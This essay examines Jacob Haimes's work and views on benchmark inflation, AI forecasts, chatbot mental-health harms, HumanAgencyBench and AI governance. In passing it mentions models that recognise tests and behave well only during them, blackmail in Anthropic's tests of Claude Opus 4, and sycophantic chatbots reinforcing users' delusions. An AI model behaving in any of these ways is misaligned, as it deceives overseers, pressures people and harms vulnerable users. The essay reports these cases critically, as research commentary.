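Ideally, a researcher would compare the public score with a score on unpublished questions from the same source. Few benchmarks include such a set, called a holdout, so the team wrote one afterwards and called it a retro-holdout. They chose TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and worked only on part of its "misconceptions" category. They based the new questions on randomly chosen originals and wrote them without language models, which might have biased the result.

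A lower score on the new questions would mean little if the new questions were simply harder, so the team required the set to pass four tests:

- Three older models that TruthfulQA couldn't have influenced had to find both sets about equally difficult. Their scores differed by between 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points, within the margin of error.
- A language model trained to tell the sets apart had to do no better than guessing. It was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% by chance.
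- People who saw two original questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They managed it 31.3% of the time, and chance would give 33.3%.
- The questions in the two sets had to be similar in meaning, by a statistical measure of how closely they resembled one another.

The team then tested 20 models on both sets and subtracted each model's new score from its old one. The gaps were as large as 16 points. GPT-3.5 scored 13.1 points lower on the new set, GPT-4 scored 11.1 lower and Mistral 7B scored 8.5 lower.

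This is careful work, and the matching tests set it apart from simply writing more questions. Scale AI's researchers had found drops of up to 13% with a new version of a school arithmetic benchmark, but when Haimes and colleagues ran their tests on that version, they could tell it from the original. Still, passing the tests shows only that the team failed to find a difference. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on difficulty was between 7 and 8 points, so the team could have missed a moderate difference. Such a difference would matter more for Mistral's gap than for the largest ones. The older models were also weak, and two sets of questions that are equally hard for a weak model may not be equally hard for a strong one.

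The paper's wording is stronger than its data supports. Haimes and colleagues define "evaluation gaming" as any process that creates a systematic gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness. That definition doesn't require intent, so a company that accidentally scraped the questions from a website has gamed the test. But they also conclude that without meaningful oversight, developers "*will* game evaluations", and most readers will take that as an accusation. The gap in the paper's data shows only that the public questions affected the scores, and leaked test data would be enough to explain that.

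Evidence of deliberate choices has to come from what companies do. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They found that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which scores to make public. Picking the best of 27 results is plainly deliberate, although the leaderboard allowed it, and it inflates a score even if no question has leaked.

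A retro-holdout is useful only briefly, because it becomes a public test as soon as its makers publish it. This one is reliable only for models whose training data ends before January 2024. Haimes and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers keep some questions private from the start and retire the benchmark once a significant gap appears. A newcomer reading an announcement therefore has reason to give more weight to tests with private questions and to check who ran them.

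### Forecasts

Even on private questions, a model's score can depend on how much computing power it uses. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on unpublished questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which a model has to find the rule from a few worked examples. François Chollet, who created the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that this run exceeded the limit on computing power, and that o3 scored 75.7% within the limit. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o about 5% earlier in 2024.

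That jump counts against the view in late 2024 that progress was running out. In November 2024, muckrAIkers' *The End of Scaling?* examined reports that companies were getting less improvement from making their models bigger. The Reuters report on its reading list said companies were seeking a new path because current methods were reaching their limits. They found one, largely by training models to reason and giving them more time to do it. The reports may have been right that one method was slowing down, but that was a poor guide to what models would soon be able to do.

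The hosts made a firmer prediction in October 2024. muckrAIkers' *Winter is Coming for OpenAI* (2024) asked why investors had just put $6.6 billion into a company that expected to lose $5 billion that year, and the hosts said they thought winter was coming. OpenAI hasn't collapsed, and it still makes some of the strongest models. One outcome they considered, that its product would become a commodity, looks more plausible because several rivals now offer comparable models. The forecast is hard to score because the hosts set no date and didn't say what would prove it wrong.

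Krawczuk changed his mind about coding tools. In muckrAIkers' *AI Skeptic PWNED by Facts and Logic* (2026), recorded in December 2025, he said he had expected debugging and integrating generated code to use up any time it saved. Then his company gave the latest version of Claude Code a file of instrument readings without column headings and asked what it could make of them. It built a reasonable viewer for the data on the first attempt. He now thought AI could take over "rote" tasks, provided a company invested enough in the data and tools. Such tasks may vary in detail but need no real thought once someone has specified them.

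Haimes said that he already held this view. He had never claimed that the technology was useless. He worried that people who don't build a program from the ground up understand it less and miss its edge cases, so somebody still has to check the result whenever it matters. The hiring managers who told MATS Research that junior engineers tend to accept badly designed code were describing the same problem. But earlier in the episode Haimes had said that the extra work of understanding generated code was still hampering the "vast majority" of its usefulness, which is closer to Krawczuk's old position than to his new one.

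The two still agreed that talk of artificial general intelligence was "bullshit", in Haimes's word. He argued that the companies had put enormous effort into coding and would have to start from almost nothing in other fields. The o3 result counts against this, because ARC-AGI-1 is built around puzzles that models haven't seen before. But the 12-point difference between o3's two scores supports a weaker version of his argument, that the resources a company spends on a task still matter a great deal. Krawczuk's reason for doubt has held up better. He said that coding is unusually easy to train for because a computer can check the answer. A computer can also check the answer to a puzzle, but it can't check most laboratory work this way.

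Haimes also still saw a bubble in AI, though he admitted that he probably understood the finances much less well than Krawczuk. He compared AI to the internet, which he loves but which also had a bubble. Krawczuk had become slightly more hopeful that the companies might survive if they raised enough money or went public early enough. There were rumours at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic would go public, but Haimes thought this might be a way to cash out early and pass the bubble on to someone else.

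## Choosing research and governance work

In February 2026, Haimes asked Ryan Kidd on Into AI Safety why MATS concentrates on catastrophic risk when the field is trying to attract as many people as possible. Kidd said that nearly all the research MATS supports would be useful even if AI never caused a catastrophe, because it makes models more reliable and less likely to do small harms. Haimes replied that he was "on the record" with a related view, that "if we resolve certain issues, we don't ever get to" the ones that worry some people.

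He thought this agreed with Kidd's answer, but the two views lead to different choices. Kidd starts from the worst case and expects ordinary benefits along the way, while Haimes starts from present problems and expects the worst case to become less likely. They would give opposite advice to someone deciding whether to look for hidden goals in models or study how chatbots affect lonely teenagers.

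### Where the argument holds and where it fails

Haimes didn't tell Kidd which issues he meant, but his complaints elsewhere suggest an example. In muckrAIkers' *AI Safety for Who?*, from autumn 2025, he objected that companies sell chatbots for every purpose without defining what they are for or where their limits lie. A law could require companies to define the purpose and limits of chatbots that people use for mental health support, and to provide evidence that they are safe for that purpose. Because careless release is the cause in both cases, the same law could later cover a model that runs hospital equipment, and regulators would already have practice in enforcing it.

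Concentrated power fits the argument even better. Haimes has said he worries about extreme concentration of wealth and power, and a small group using AI to control everyone else, which some people fear will happen one day, would be a larger version of the same problem.

The argument fails for dangers that come from a system's abilities. Regulators who practise on chatbots too weak to recognise a test wouldn't learn to catch a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. The blackmail in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 is closer to this kind of problem, and no rule about mental health products would have revealed it. Liability also has a limit, because it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay.

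Even where the causes are shared, the remedy has to be in place before the stronger systems are. So Haimes has a good reason to work on present harms, but "don't ever get to" is too strong. He doesn't seem to think everyone should make his choice, since he went on to praise MATS for supporting many different approaches.

### How far he doubts the singularity

Some of the people Haimes had in mind expect the stronger systems to arrive very suddenly. In the November 2025 Into AI Safety episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he interviewed Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who has written a paper against this idea. Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that some quantity, usually the intelligence of AI systems, will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a fundamental break in human history.

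Haimes illustrated this with a system that takes two months to design a better version of itself, which then takes one month to do the same. If each version halves the time again, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, so an unlimited number of improvements fits into four months. Thorstad said the hypothesis usually involves this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential and would reach infinity in a finite time.

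Haimes shares much of his guest's doubt. He called intelligence a "very problematic" concept, though he accepted Thorstad's reply that one can restate the hypothesis in terms of scores on reasoning tests. He also said it "would be really convenient" if humanity faced great danger this century but, having survived it, would be safe for about a billion years, a belief Thorstad had described.

Haimes himself added a comparison with Pascal's mugging, in which someone promises a reward, or threatens suffering, so enormous that obeying them seems rational however unlikely their story is. He explained it with an older puzzle, the St Petersburg game. The pot starts at $2 and doubles each time a coin lands heads, and the first tail ends the game. The chance that the game ends on toss *k* is 1/2<sup>k</sup> and the prize is then 2<sup>k</sup> dollars, so every possible length adds one dollar to the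 expected winnings, and the total is infinite. In theory a player should pay any price to play, but Haimes thought it would be stupid to pay even $20. Nobody could pay out after a hundred heads in a row (the prize would be over 10<sup>30</sup> dollars), and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

That is a fair reply to someone who argues from a tiny chance of a vast outcome. It doesn't work against people who put the risk this century at 10% or 20%, the figures Thorstad used when describing his opponents. Their estimates may be badly wrong, but that is a disagreement about the evidence.

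Haimes and his guest, Thorstad, disagreed about philanthropic spending. Thorstad wants philanthropists to spend less on existential risk and more on poverty and disease. Haimes pointed out that safety funding is tiny compared with what technology companies spend, and thought it might be good that some money goes to safety. He put total spending on AI safety in 2024 at about $180 million, compared with $150 billion of private investment in AI. By his count, Open Philanthropy still gave about twice as much to global health as to AI safety. He admitted that safety funding is, to an extent, how he gets paid.

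Haimes was harsher than Thorstad about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is behind much of the funding. He said it had become an echo chamber with a lot of groupthink, while Thorstad credited it with inviting its critics to speak.

AI that improves steadily can still become dangerous, so doubting the singularity isn't enough to defend Haimes's argument about present problems. Thorstad himself said that other arguments for concern, and the data behind them, had been getting better. When Haimes asked whether the AI bubble would burst, Thorstad declined to make a forecast. He warned that sceptics had embarrassed themselves by saying AI would never do something that it did six months later.

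### Chatbots that seem human

The present harm Haimes discusses in most detail is what chatbots do to people who confide in them. In *AI Safety for Who?*, he and Krawczuk argued that the methods companies use to make chatbots "safe" also make them seem human.

After its first round of training, a language model only continues the text it receives. Companies then use instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with helpful answers, so that it replies as an assistant and calls itself "I". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the answers they prefer from several, and the company trains the model to give answers like those. The resulting model sounds like a person whom users enjoy talking to, and it appears in a window that looks like a text conversation. Haimes said that humans evolved to empathise with anything that gives such social cues, so companies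 gain trust they haven't earned.

Krawczuk went further, saying that without AI safety there would be no current wave of AI sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) or of the mental health tragedies associated with it. In his view, people who think of AI as an intelligence with values to align have to make it act like a human to check those values.

Haimes put more of the blame on companies' pursuit of human-like products. He preferred to call the chatbot a catalyst or a "triggering risk factor" rather than a "cause", because mental health crises result from a combination of things, including genetics and upbringing.

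His version is easier to defend. Krawczuk's own example was ELIZA, a program from 1966 that mostly repeated people's statements back to them and asked for more. It convinced some people that it had feelings, even though nobody had done any alignment work on it. Krawczuk also granted that companies use instruction tuning because it is very useful, which would have been reason enough to adopt it even without safety researchers.

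The worry itself has support. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda* describes how companion chatbots that mirror and flatter users, and remember what they said, can turn fragile ideas into fixed beliefs. But the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a study of US college students in which 63% said that AI companions had reduced their loneliness or anxiety. Self-reports like these can't show that the chatbots caused the improvement, and a product can comfort most of its users while seriously harming a few. Researchers most need to find out how many users are seriously harmed.

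Haimes returned to the subject in 2026 with *Holding the Human Line*, an episode about psychological harm from AI. Into AI Safety's *Jacob Haimes* page lists his guests as Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, and Allan Brooks, its programme director. Interviews like this can show how such harm develops, but not how common it is.

In *AI Safety for Who?*, Haimes said that Anthropic's updated terms ruled out therapy but made an exception for "wellness". He thought it unfair to make users diagnose themselves, because someone who talks to a chatbot about stress may be describing the symptoms of an illness.

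Krawczuk asked Haimes what research he would recommend to people who don't want to become "corporate enablers", and Haimes chose work on operational design domains. Engineers use this term for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as the roads and weather a self-driving car can handle. Haimes suggested comparing chatbots with the software that already exists for a particular purpose. For example, mental health software has to meet fairly strong rules, and a researcher could document where chatbots that people use for mental health fail to meet them. A newcomer from health care or product safety could do this without much computing power.

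A general assistant is a difficult case because it has no single domain. Haimes would judge it by how people use it, so a company couldn't escape the rules with a disclaimer. But the company would then have to detect those uses in private conversations, and users would lose some privacy.

### Measuring support for human agency

Haimes also helped build a test of how AI assistants treat their users. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. Haimes is the third of its four authors and lists the Odyssean Institute among his affiliations. The paper starts from a worry that people will gradually lose control of their future as they hand more decisions to AI. If that happens, it is a good example of a present problem and a later one with the same cause.

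The benchmark covers six behaviours. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, following the team's instructions and examples, and then rated the messages for quality. The team kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters by similarity and took the most central message from each. They gave the resulting tests, 3,000 in all, to 25 models.

Another OpenAI model, o3, marked the answers. Each answer started with ten points and lost some for each listed fault. In one test, a student wants help understanding a result in statistics but doesn't want a direct explanation. One model asked a guiding question, suggested an experiment and scored ten. Another model explained the result directly and scored zero, the minimum, because its deductions totalled 18 points.

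| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a dense paragraph containing one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and says they will act on it | 39.2% |
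| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance but not the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, but they were the worst at accepting a user's odd values, scoring 25.1%. On deferring important decisions, Anthropic averaged 59.5%, OpenAI 26.1% and xAI 17.8%. The typical answer expressed some hesitation but still recommended what to do.

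The results on social boundaries are the most useful for the argument about RLHF. Three Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94%, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Anthropic had trained both generations to follow instructions, so that kind of training doesn't force a chatbot to accept the role of girlfriend or financial adviser. This counts against Krawczuk's claim that the harm is built into alignment and supports Haimes's emphasis on companies' choices. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that companies may have incentives to stop building models that refuse such relationships, but the researchers couldn't see how Anthropic had trained either generation.

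The scores don't measure harm. Nobody has shown that people who use a high-scoring assistant end up with more control over their lives, and the paper calls for randomised trials to test this. Each test is a single message in English, whereas dependence on a chatbot presumably builds up over many conversations. The newest models tested date from 2025.

A deeper problem is that people disagree about what supports agency. An adult who asks a chatbot to choose between two jobs has decided to delegate, and a model that refuses overrides that decision. The team asked 468 people to assess 900 of the answers and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The o3 model's agreement with the average person was 0.58, which is reassuring about o3 but also shows how little consensus there was to match.

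Sturgeon and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat the scores as a target. They have published the software that writes the tests, so other researchers can produce new questions. This partly avoids the problem of leaked questions that Haimes studied in *Benchmark Inflation*.

### Making companies act

Research like this won't change much unless somebody can make companies act on it. Haimes would prefer to do this through liability. In *AI Safety for Who?* he said that if someone uses a chatbot for mental health support and dies, the company that made it should be liable. His own point about multiple causes would make this hard to apply, because the company's lawyers would raise it in every case.

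The hosts disagreed about whether the rules for self-driving cars are a good model. Krawczuk thought they were, because a developer needs a permit to test a car, must state the conditions in which it will be safe and faces liability if that statement is wrong. Haimes said the rules work only for developers who act in good faith. Tesla sells a feature called "Full Self-Driving" while, in the hosts' account, avoiding the testing rules. Haimes is right that a regulator should plan for companies like Tesla, and an AI company that calls therapy "wellness" is doing much the same thing.

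Buyers can also apply pressure without waiting for a new law. In October 2025 Haimes interviewed Alistair Lowe-Norris, the chief responsible AI officer at Iridius, about compliance standards. In his notes, Haimes mentioned companies' "empty promises" and said the episode covered narrowly defined systems and using purchasing requirements to encourage responsible practice. A large customer can, for example, refuse to buy from suppliers that lack certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Because the standard applies to the organisation, certification doesn't prove that a particular chatbot is safe.

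Haimes is less consistent about legislation. When Kidd told him that AI governance matters only if the administration cares enough to carry it out, he answered, "That is too real." Yet he clearly thinks writing to legislators is worthwhile. The Into AI Safety episode *Making Your Voice Heard w/ Tristan Williams & Felix de Simone* is about an AI Safety Camp project on whether it is helpful for more people to contact their representatives about AI, and Haimes answers in his notes, "hint, it is".

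The team advises people to find out what their legislator cares about, ask for support for a particular bill and tell a personal story about why it matters to them. A 2018 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with congressional offices, suggested that as few as 50 emails can influence the legislative agenda. That is encouraging for a small group in one district, but getting an issue onto the agenda is much easier than passing a law, and there is less evidence that emails help with passing one.

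Some campaigns have had more success at the state level. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, credited the activist Sneha Revanur with helping to pass two AI laws, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. These successes suggest that Kidd's remark applies mainly to the federal government, though two are too few to show how often such campaigns work.

According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an October 2025 Gallup poll found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, while the federal government was removing barriers for the industry. This could mean that public opinion has little influence, or that legislators doubt that voters care enough about AI to change how they vote. If the second is true, letters to legislators should help, because writing one takes more effort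 than answering a poll and so better shows that a voter cares.

Haimes has also interviewed people who want much stronger measures. In Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*, from June 2025, he spoke to the onboarding lead of a volunteer movement that wants to pause development of the most powerful models. In April 2026 he interviewed Su Cizem, an analyst at the Future Society, about AI red lines, which are limits that countries would agree never to cross. According to his notes, they discussed why voluntary commitments from AI companies "aren't enough", which fits his own distrust of them. The interviews show that he thinks both proposals deserve a hearing, but not whether he supports either.

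Both proposals address dangers that his argument about present problems leaves out, since a pause or a red line can stop a system whose abilities would make it dangerous. The reading list for Into AI Safety's *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem* includes the Global Call for AI Red Lines and an evaluation of companies' own safety frameworks. An agreement of this kind would need inspectors who can tell when a model is close to a line. The inspectors would depend on tests for dangerous abilities, the sort of research that Kidd's fellows do.
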